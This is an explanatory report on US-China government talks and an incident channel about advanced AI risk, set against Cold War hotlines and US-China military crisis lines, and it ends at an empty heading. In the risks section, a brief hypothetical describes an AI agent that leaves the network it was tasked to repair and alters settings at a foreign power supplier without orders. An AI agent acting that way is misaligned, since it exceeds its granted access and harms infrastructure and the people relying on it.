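# U.S. diplomatic channels with China on the risks of advanced AI

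## What these channels are and which AI risks they are meant to cover

The United States and the People's Republic of China (PRC) are home to the companies that build the most capable AI models, and since 2023 the two governments have tried several times to discuss the dangers of those models. American and Chinese officials first met to do so in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. President Donald Trump's administration started over in 2026, and in September of that year the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents involving AI. They have remained rivals throughout. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Trump's officials say openly that they intend to keep the American lead.

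"Advanced AI", or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2026, US documents have used "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because Trump dislikes the older term. In those documents, SI means AI in general, not only AI that surpasses humans. Beijing still uses "AI". In September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two texts, both included in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the same dialogue.

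Each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, called a readout, and the two can differ in more than wording. According to the White House readout of Biden's 2023 meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, both men affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the Chinese readout was vaguer.

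### Four forms of contact

Officials and reporters use "talks", "channel" and "hotline" almost interchangeably, but they are different things, and two governments may have one without the others.

In a leaders' statement, two heads of state affirm the same principle at the same meeting, as Biden and Xi did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of that announcement, and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. A leaders' statement puts a leader's authority behind a principle and can set officials to work, as the 2023 statement on AI talks did, but it provides no way to check whether anyone keeps to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after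 the Shenzhen summit of November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military action, but Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the commitment will work.

A dialogue is a series of scheduled meetings between government delegations, with no duty to reach an agreement. Diplomats call this Track 1, meaning that the participants speak for their governments. The delegations can compare how each country tests a model before release, find out what the other side means by a phrase such as "loss of control", and get to know officials they might later need to call. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay limited to this kind of exchange. They use the term "parallel", from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, for an arrangement in which each government adopts a safety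 measure because it finds the measure sensible, not in return for a concession. Other analysts hope for limits that both sides accept. In either case, the meetings follow a timetable, so they are of little use in an emergency, and either government can decline to return for the next round.

An incident channel is a standing line by which one government can promptly warn the other of a serious event involving AI. Washington and Beijing agreed to one in 2026, which they have announced as a "communication channel". On the eve of the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement gave its staffing or the steps that would follow an alert. The comparison some people have made to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue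 amid AI tensions*, is therefore premature, since a hotline is a direct link, open at all hours, for governments or militaries in a crisis.

A well-run channel can carry an explanation to the other capital while officials there are still deciding how to respond, which may be very valuable. But a government has to choose to send the message, and one whose own company has just lost control of a model may prefer to keep quiet. Even when a message is sent, the channel cannot prove that it is true.

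Track 2 talks bring together experts who do not speak for their governments. Craig Mundie, a former research executive at Microsoft, has joined such talks with people from Tsinghua University in Beijing and from large AI companies, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Participants told the newspaper that they had discussed the safety of frontier models, technical guardrails and strategic stability (roughly, what keeps two armed powers from going to war). Private experts can suggest ideas that officials could not risk proposing, and they can keep meeting when official talks have stopped. But they cannot commit their governments to anything, and what they learn is useful only if officials at home are willing to listen.

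### The risks officials name

According to Digital Watch, people familiar with preparations for the Beijing summit of May 2026 told The Wall Street Journal beforehand that the new talks might cover misuse of powerful models by non-state actors, models that behave in unexpected ways, and autonomous military systems.

A non-state actor is a person or group, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist organisation, that does not act for a government. In May 2026, Bessent put the danger from such actors first. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, while the Beijing summit was under way, that Bessent had spoken of a protocol of best practices to keep them from exploiting the most powerful models. The worry had become concrete on April 7, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown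 flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. A gang with a comparable model and no safeguards could look for such a flaw in the software that hospitals use, and then hold hospitals in several countries to ransom at once.

Anyone, including the gang, can download an open-source model and alter it without the developer's knowledge, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open source. An American hospital's safety therefore depends partly on how carefully Chinese laboratories test the models they release.

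Misuse by third parties can still divide the two governments, although it should be the easiest danger for them to discuss because neither is the culprit. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and recommends a continued American lead as the best defence.

Unexpected behaviour by an AI system can cause harm that nobody intended. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the talks cover unreliable models, which state falsehoods, write defective code or give mistaken recommendations, with catastrophic results for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers or operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Suppose that a company in one country sets an AI agent to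 find and repair weaknesses in its own network. The agent follows a connection out of that network and begins changing settings at an electricity supplier in the other country. Nobody ordered this, and the company may not know about it for hours. Engineers at the supplier see an intrusion from the territory of a rival power.

Military AI can cause accidents or escalation even when it belongs to a government and works roughly as designed. For example, an autonomous drone on patrol might mistake a fishing boat for an attacker and fire, and the commander on the other side might see a deliberate strike and retaliate. The two countries' leaders have gone further in public on military use than on any other area, with statements on nuclear weapons in 2024 and on major military action in 2026. Those statements address who makes the decision, but a human commander who relies on an AI system's mistaken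 reading of a radar screen can still give a disastrous order.

These categories are more useful for setting an agenda than for responding to an emergency. In the first hours after a power failure, the affected government may not know whether the cause was a criminal group, an AI system outside human control, or a foreign military. That uncertainty is a large part of the reason for having a channel.

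### The argument for talking, and the objections

Officials of both administrations have made much the same case for talking to a rival about AI. In general form it goes like this:

1. Some of the harm that AI can do crosses borders, whoever built the model.
2. A government that suffers such harm may take an accident, or a criminal's work, for an attack by its rival.
3. A prompt explanation from the rival could correct the mistake, provided that the two have arranged beforehand how to send one.
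4. Neither government has to trust the other, or give anything up, in order to do this.

The fear of a mistaken attack gives the two governments a stronger reason to cooperate than the fact that the harm crosses borders. Open-source models and connected networks make that fact hard to dispute, but each government could respond by protecting only its own hospitals and power stations.

This fear of miscalculation comes from military encounters at sea and in the air. In 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter. Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2023 that the two countries' positions on sea and air space had hardened so far that another such incident would be nearly impossible to de-escalate. That year Biden called restored contact between the two militaries "critically important" for avoiding deadly miscalculation, as Chalfant (2023) reported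 in *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*. A year later, in its readout of Biden's last summit with Xi, archived by The American Presidency Project, the White House justified open channels as a way to stop competition "veering into conflict or confrontation". In November 2026 Bessent applied the same reasoning to AI, saying that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

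American officials have been blunt about trust between the two countries. Biden told Xi in 2023 that the countries were in competition, according to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). Two years later, Bessent said "We're always going to be rivals", but added that the two countries could do some things together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). In the November 2026 speech, he warned against "illusions" about their differences.

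Talking still requires a little trust. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so that message is useful only if the listener gives it some credence. The listener can check it against its own evidence, though, and will be easier to persuade if the sender's earlier warnings proved accurate. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measure" for a step like this, which makes each side's conduct easier for the other to interpret.

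Opponents raise three objections to the talks. The first is that they leak valuable knowledge. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The second is that talks buy time for Beijing. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) describes Xi as seeking to buy time in the wider relationship, though not in the AI talks specifically. The third is that treating Beijing as a partner in AI safety lends legitimacy to a government that uses AI to watch and censor its own people.

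### Who handles the subject

No U.S. department has permanent responsibility for AI talks with China. Under Biden, the White House and the State Department ran them. Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant at the White House, and Seth Center, a State Department official, led the team of technical experts that went to Geneva. Under Trump, the Treasury took over. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the preparations in 2026, and U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined him for the talks in New York that September, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

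The Chinese officials involved changed as well. China sent political and foreign policy officials to Geneva. In 2026, Vice Finance Minister Liao Min worked on setting up the new talks, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade, met Bessent in New York. MacCarthy and Schonander also relay a rumour from that summer that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body.

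The United States and China now discuss AI through the same channel as tariffs. China's Commerce Ministry described the New York exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Using this channel is attractive because the trade negotiators already meet often and have access to their leaders, but it also leaves AI safety to people whose main job is bargaining. In New York, the Americans tried to keep AI safety separate from trade bargaining by leaving chip export controls out of their proposal for incident alerts, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

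Responsibility for an American channel can shift easily because the channel depends on the president's choice rather than a treaty. Bessent said that the current dialogue began at Trump's direction, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). A new president can give the subject to another department or drop it, and the appointees who know their Chinese counterparts usually leave office with the president who chose them. Xi, by contrast, has led the Chinese side at every summit since the talks began.

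### The main meetings, 2023 to 2026

- November 15, 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi agree to start government talks on AI.
- May 2024, Geneva: American and Chinese officials hold the first such talks.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- September 20, 2026, New York: Bessent proposes a system of incident alerts to He Lifeng.
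- September 23 to 25, 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agree to the dialogue and the incident channel during a state visit, with a further round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).
- November 2026, Shenzhen: by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agree that humans must take part in any major military action.
- December 2026, Miami: Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in the year, at the G20 summit.

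## Earlier crisis lines with Moscow and Beijing, and how they performed

The Cold War "red telephone", to which some people have compared the AI incident channel of 2026, was a teleprinter circuit between the Pentagon and Moscow that opened in 1963. The two governments later promised to report certain nuclear dangers to each other, and in 1987 they agreed to set up message centres staffed day and night. Since 1998 American officials have tried to build something similar with Beijing. The Soviet links kept carrying messages even in years when relations were very bad, but Chinese officials have several times declined to answer when the Americans most wanted to talk.

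### The hotline to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long letters. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link, which opened on August 30.

The United States and the Soviet Union chose text for the hotline because a leader talking through an interpreter can speak rashly, and the interpreter can make mistakes. A typed message gives the sender time to check the wording and leaves the receiver with a record. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated. American military staff and translators kept watch at the Pentagon terminal, and the two sides tested the circuit every hour with harmless passages, including some from Shakespeare. Satellite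 connections followed in the 1970s and fax machines in the 1980s.

The link had its first serious test in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the American fleet launched aircraft to help it. Soviet warships were nearby, so Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin where the planes were going and why. The message was easy to believe because the Soviet navy could see whether the planes did what Johnson had said they would.

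Twelve years later the line worked just as well, but the Soviet reply was false. President Jimmy Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. In fact, Soviet troops had just killed the Afghan leader. Carter said publicly that Brezhnev's answer was untrue.

### What Moscow and Washington had to report

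The 1963 memorandum gave the two leaders a means of talking and left it to them whether to use it. The agreement on nuclear accidents, which the two governments signed on September 30, 1971, added duties. Under it, each government must:

- tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, if it could create a risk of nuclear war;
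- tell the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems, where that too could create a risk of nuclear war;
- give advance notice of any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The government whose weapon is involved must also do all it can to make the weapon harmless. The phrase about the risk of war leaves much room for judgement, because the government that had the accident decides whether it is that serious. The requirement to give notice of launches leaves much less. In 1972 the two countries also signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It set rules for warships and aircraft that met on the high seas and required notice of activities dangerous to shipping, including missile launches.

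The hotline was a poor place for routine notices of this kind, because any message on a line between leaders is alarming in itself. So in September 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed an agreement to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, with a fax link between them. The protocol, posted on the Federation of American Scientists website, requires both governments to send the launch notices of the 1971 and 1972 agreements through the centers. It leaves the two sides to agree on the scope and format of the information, so that staff do not have to invent a message each time.

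Washington put its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the State Department, and Moscow put its own in the Ministry of Defence. Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the American center around the clock, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Its watch officers send and translate notices. *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* describes the two offices as centers for communication, not crisis management, so the people on duty relay messages and do not negotiate. The centers may also carry voluntary "good will" notices, according to a 1988 White House statement in the archive of the American Presidency Project.

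The U.S. Nuclear Risk Reduction Center sent its first message on April 6, 1988, to give notice of a missile launch, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres (NRRC) 10th Anniversary* (1998). FAS counts 1,800 messages between the United States and the Soviet Union that year, to support two agreements. By 1997 the American center was handling 15,000 notices a year under twenty agreements, some of them with other countries.

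It is hard to say how many wars, if any, all this has prevented. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, concede that the centers' contribution is difficult to measure but argue that they have proved their worth. (Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.) They also report that staff at both ends test the line every two hours. The best evidence for their view may be how the link has held up since Russia invaded Ukraine. When Moscow suspended New START in February 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required but said it would keep announcing launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement.

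In 2013 Washington and Moscow also agreed to use the centers for serious incidents in cyberspace, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the American presidential election. The equipment delivered the message, which is an encouraging precedent for an AI channel. The results are less encouraging, since American intelligence agencies reported further Russian interference in later elections.

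Chernobyl shows what can happen when nobody has a duty to report an accident. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing to the outside world until the evening of April 28, after monitors at a Swedish power station had picked up the radiation. The hotline was working, but the 1971 agreement covered weapons, not civilian power stations. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention at the International Atomic Energy Agency that requires a country to promptly report the time, place and nature of a nuclear accident whose radiation may cross a border. The United States and China are both parties. If a company lost control of an AI model, its government would be in much the same position as the Soviet government in 1986.

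### The links with Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a voice link between their presidents in 1998. In 2008 they set up another, the Defense Telephone Link, between the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry. To use the defence link, one side requests a call, and the other decides whether to accept and who will speak, so in practice it is a secure line for calls arranged in advance. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had tried such lines in a crisis, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room.

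The militaries also meet regularly to discuss safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. That agreement set up talks but no rules for ships and aircraft. The two governments announced such rules in two memoranda in November 2014, when President Barack Obama visited Beijing.

One of these memoranda covers notification of major military activities. Each side undertakes to tell the other about developments such as new defence strategies, and to arrange for observers at some exercises. The other covers encounters at sea and in the air, including how to signal, what distance to keep and which manoeuvres to avoid. In 2015 the two sides added rules for aircraft and a procedure for using the Defense Telephone Link in a crisis. Neither memorandum is legally binding, and neither requires notice of missile launches. When China fired an intercontinental missile into the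 Pacific in September 2024, it gave Washington some warning, which the Pentagon welcomed as a step in the right direction. China did so voluntarily, whereas Russia has to give at least 24 hours' notice of such a launch.

The closest precedent with China for an AI channel dates from September 2015, when Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Their ministers were to meet twice a year to review how each country answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. The agreement included a hotline for officials to raise problems with those requests at a higher level. The hotline was therefore meant for complaints about police work and was not designed for the first hour of an attack. Its authority also depended on the ministers' meetings, which stopped after October 2017.

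### The lines under strain

The telephone link between the American and Chinese leaders failed early. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologise. Jiang did not take the call for a week, while crowds in Beijing threw stones at the American embassy.

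On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the island. Washington said the fighter had flown too close, while Beijing said the EP-3 had turned into it. For roughly the first twelve hours, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get a senior Chinese official to discuss the collision. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days, until Prueher delivered a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. The two governments settled the affair through the ambassador and the Chinese Foreign Ministry, without using the telephone line between their leaders.

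Beijing cut off contact more deliberately in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On August 5 the Chinese Foreign Ministry cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. It also suspended cooperation on other subjects, including climate change and illegal drugs. The Defense Telephone Link was not on the list, but American officials said senior Chinese officers were not returning calls from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. China was holding large military exercises around Taiwan at the time, so the danger of a mistake was higher than usual.

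On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States for several days. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing called it a civilian weather craft blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. A few days later, its defense ministry said the American use of force had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The refusal did little damage because the balloon had already been shot down. A call four days earlier, when American commanders were still working out what the balloon was, could have been more useful.

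Chinese officers have also taken difficult calls. In October 2020, American intelligence indicated that Beijing feared a US attack in the last weeks before the presidential election. Milley telephoned his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Li took both calls. Both times Milley was reassuring a government that feared a surprise, whereas in 1999 and 2023 the callers wanted to discuss something the Americans had already done to China or to Chinese property.

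The two governments agreed to restore military contact at Biden's 2023 summit with Xi in Woodside. Beijing next refused contact in November 2024, when its defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a regional gathering in Laos. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) called this the first breakdown in a year. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. A successful summit between Biden and Xi in Lima only a few days earlier did not prevent the refusal.

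### Why Beijing leaves the phone ringing

American officials see a crisis line as safety equipment. Two governments need it most when they are angriest with each other, so cutting it off in anger makes no sense. U.S. officials learned this from dealing with the Soviet Union, when each side could destroy the other within an hour and both feared the same mistake.

Chinese officials instead attribute the danger to American ships and aircraft that operate close to China's coast, thousands of kilometres from home. In their view, a crisis line that makes surveillance flights less risky also makes them easier to continue. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said at a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace.

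American negotiators tend to think that a working line builds trust, but Chinese officials say that the United States must first respect China's main interests, above all over Taiwan. They also say that friendly contact straight after an insult would lead Washington to think the insult had no consequences. Refusing a call is an easy way to penalize Washington, and it is easy to reverse. It also leaves the Americans unsure what China will do next, which may be useful to the country with the weaker military.

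Some of the silence may result from how China's military is run rather than from policy. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The defence minister handles foreign contacts but does not command the troops. In the first hours of a crisis, an officer who answers the phone may have no instructions and good reason to fear saying the wrong thing. In 2001 the leadership relied partly on its own military's account of what had happened, and the military had an interest in blaming the American pilot.

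Washington has not always followed its own argument. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary in 2001, cut back military exchanges after the EP-3 collision. In 2018 the United States withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise and imposed sanctions on Li Shangfu over purchases of Russian weapons. The sanctions were still in force when Li became defense minister in 2023, and Beijing cited them in refusing to let him meet Austin. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing the day before the balloon was shot down. American officials would reasonably answer that visits and exercises differ from emergency calls, but Chinese officials can fairly reply that Washington also withholds contact to show displeasure.

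China's argument is strongest for patrols near its coast, where one side can end the risk by staying away. It is much weaker for a balloon over Montana or an AI model that escapes from a laboratory in either country, because withdrawing ships would not remove those dangers.

### Military crisis communications in 2026

At the Washington summit of September 2026, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI dialogue and the AI incident channel are among the eight numbered items in that text, while the military memorandum appears after the list, in a closing sentence that also covers the search for the remains of missing American servicemen. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) calls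 the Chinese statement light on details, but quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

U.S. and Chinese officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Cynthia Carras, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese. They discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis and quicker ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry gave a similar summary. Its spokesperson, Chen Xi, spoke of avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation", Xinhua reported in *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026).

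By the middle of the month the memorandum was still unsigned. This time the delay seems to have come from the American side. According to a Russian report (Tserkovny, 2026), sources told the South China Morning Post that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the talks, and that negotiators hoped to finish before the summit in Shenzhen.

The older arrangements are also running again. From November 18 to 20, officers of both militaries met in Shanghai under the 1998 maritime agreement and reviewed how they had applied the 2014 encounter rules during the year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Beijing had cancelled these meetings in 2022. In Global Times's *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a Chinese military expert said that effective emergency mechanisms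 could keep unexpected incidents from escalating. Pentagon officials could make the same argument. But none of these statements includes a promise to answer a call during a dispute over Taiwan, and only such a dispute would show whether Beijing has changed its mind.

### What made a line usable

The Soviet links worked partly because answering them did not require a political decision. Crews at each end had standing orders to receive, translate and pass on every message, so the Americans could reach the Soviet defence ministry at any hour without a minister's consent. By contrast, a call on the Defense Telephone Link cannot begin until somebody in Beijing agrees to it. Written messages would help because Chinese officials could read them even while refusing to talk.

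Constant use of the lines mattered too. Staff who have handled years of launch notices and test messages know the equipment and the message format when an urgent message arrives, and they have some idea how truthful the other side usually is. If a line carries only bad news, every use of it attracts attention, and refusing to answer becomes a way to make a point.

Moscow and Washington also agreed in advance which events they had to report. Officials can send a launch notice even when relations are terrible, because doing so is neither an admission of fault nor a favour to the other side. Accidents are harder to report because officials may be embarrassed and can use a vague reporting duty as an excuse to wait. An AI agreement would need a threshold that people can apply quickly, such as the failure of a power grid or an AI agent active on foreign government networks.

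Advance notice can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway. The Norwegian government had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the information did not reach the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin had activated his nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. In an AI incident, the engineers who first notice an intrusion would be in the position of those radar crews, and many of them work for private companies with no connection to the U.S. or Chinese government's crisis line.

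## The first government talks on AI: Woodside and Geneva, 2023 to 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 that their governments would discuss the dangers of AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. This first effort was planned as a conversation, not as a crisis line. The two governments then discussed holding a second round, but it never took place.

### One sentence at Woodside

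Biden and Xi met on November 15, 2023, at Filoli, a country house about 40 kilometres south of San Francisco. Before the meeting, a senior White House official said Xi had gathered so much personal power that diplomacy at lower levels often led nowhere, according to BenarNews' *Xi and Biden reinstate direct military talks* (2023). If that was right, Chinese ministries were unlikely to discuss AI seriously with Americans until Xi had approved it.

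The summit's three main results were renewed cooperation against illegal drugs, renewed contact between the two militaries, and an agreement to hold talks on AI. The AI agreement was the least developed. The White House readout, archived by The American Presidency Project, gave AI one sentence, with no date, place or agenda. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) was just as brief. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and pointed out that neither government had explained what form the talks would take.

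At the same summit, Biden told Xi that the United States would keep acting to stop its advanced technologies from undermining American security, which in practice meant limiting sales of AI chips. Biden had offered to talk about AI and refused to relax those limits on the same day, and Chinese officials treated the two as parts of one subject from then on.

### Six months of preparation

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raised the matter with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok in late January 2024. They met for about twelve hours over two days. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024), an unnamed senior official told reporters that both sides still wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and expected to do so in the spring. The official added that such channels did not mean a change in the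 American approach to China.

Wang, for his part, complained that nobody should politicise or overstretch security, or use it to hold back another country's development. The Diplomat (2024) reported that the Chinese readout also recorded an agreement to keep discussing "the boundary between national security and economic activities". Sullivan confirmed a few days later that he and Wang had discussed that boundary and disagreed about it. Chinese diplomats would make the same argument in Geneva almost four months later.

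Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the talks on April 26, after meeting Xi and Wang in Beijing. He said the two sides would meet "in the coming weeks" to share their views on the risks of advanced AI and how to manage them (Washington Examiner, *US and China to launch AI dialogue 'in the coming weeks'*).

On May 13, the day before the meeting, the two governments described the agenda differently. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) says the talks would focus on how each government understands and tries to address the risks of advanced AI systems. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports a longer list from the Chinese foreign ministry, consisting of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase that could cover anything,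 including chip controls.

### How Biden's officials justified the talks

Sullivan gave the fullest explanation in a speech and discussion on January 30, 2024, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*. He began by admitting that American governments had spent decades trying to change China and had failed. He said China would remain a major power, and he did not expect the competition to reach a neat and decisive end. The two countries would have to keep competing while, as he put it, inhabiting the same planet.

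A competition like that needs constant attention to keep it from turning into a war. Sullivan compared the work to gardening. In his view, regular contact could clear up misperceptions and prevent major surprises, and the United States had decades of experience talking to competitors when its interests required it. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that an official who briefed journalists in May, before the Geneva meeting, presented it as a continuation of Cold War efforts with the Soviet Union to prevent a nuclear war. An official at the same briefing said that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy", especially on AI, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024).

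Sullivan also had to answer critics who said American officials were chasing Beijing and called the Cabinet's many trips to China in 2023 one-sided. He replied that the trips had opened the way for many Chinese officials to visit Washington. He also argued that investment at home and closer alliances had put the United States in a better position to negotiate.

Sullivan said the administration wanted only a few working-level consultations in carefully chosen areas, and had no interest in rebuilding the large dialogues of earlier years or in "dialogue just for dialogue's sake".

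Sullivan explained the focus on AI risk when Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked him about AI in open and closed societies. He said that the American vision of AI governance was very different from China's, so the dialogue would concentrate on managing risks. Officials can share what they know about a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, even if they will never agree about censorship.

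On Friday, May 10, U.S. officials told reporters that the talks would not promote technical collaboration or joint work on frontier research, and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), Washington had revised its export rules several times in the previous 18 months to reduce China's imports of Nvidia chips. Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* cites Reuters reporting that Washington also planned to protect the most advanced American AI models from China and Russia.

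The same officials kept expectations low. They promised an exchange of views on technical risks and a chance to state concerns directly, but no deliverables. Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* that the delegations would also discuss how each country defines "risk" and "safety", and that nobody expected a joint statement. When asked whether the United States would give priority to keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, an official said only that the talks would cover the full range of risks. Another hoped to find out whether some rules might suit all countries, even while Washington and Beijing competed to write them. U.S. officials had also consulted allies to bring China a "unified message".

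### Where the reasoning was weak

There is a good argument for keeping chips out of a safety dialogue. If Beijing could earn chips by promising to test its models, it would want something in return for every safety measure, including those that China ought to take for its own sake. A promise about testing also would not stop the Chinese military from using American technology, which is the danger that export controls are meant to address.

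The U.S. approach worked only if Chinese officials believed that the technology controls were narrow. Sullivan said in January that the restrictions were "not about holding anybody back", and Blinken said much the same in Beijing in April (U.S. Mission China, *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at a Press Availability*, 2024). But eight days before the Geneva talks, Blinken told cybersecurity specialists in San Francisco that where technologies had clear links to military power and human rights abuses, "we have to slow down our competitors' efforts". He also called advanced semiconductors the backbone of frontier AI (Blinken, *2024 RSA Conference Address*, 2024).

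These statements can be reconciled, since slowing an army is different from slowing an economy. But the same chips can train a model for a hospital or a missile programme, so a Chinese official had little reason to find the distinction reassuring. In January, Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, asked Sullivan whether Washington should admit to Beijing that some of its security measures would hurt the Chinese economy. Sullivan answered that his officials had told Beijing in advance what they were doing and why, and that China had long taken security measures that harmed Americans.

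The administration was also unclear about what would count as success. In January, Sullivan said the working-level consultations should "achieve results", but in May his colleagues said the AI talks would not aim for any. They may have been managing expectations, but talks with no intended result and no flexibility on China's main concern gave China little reason to return.

### The meeting in Geneva

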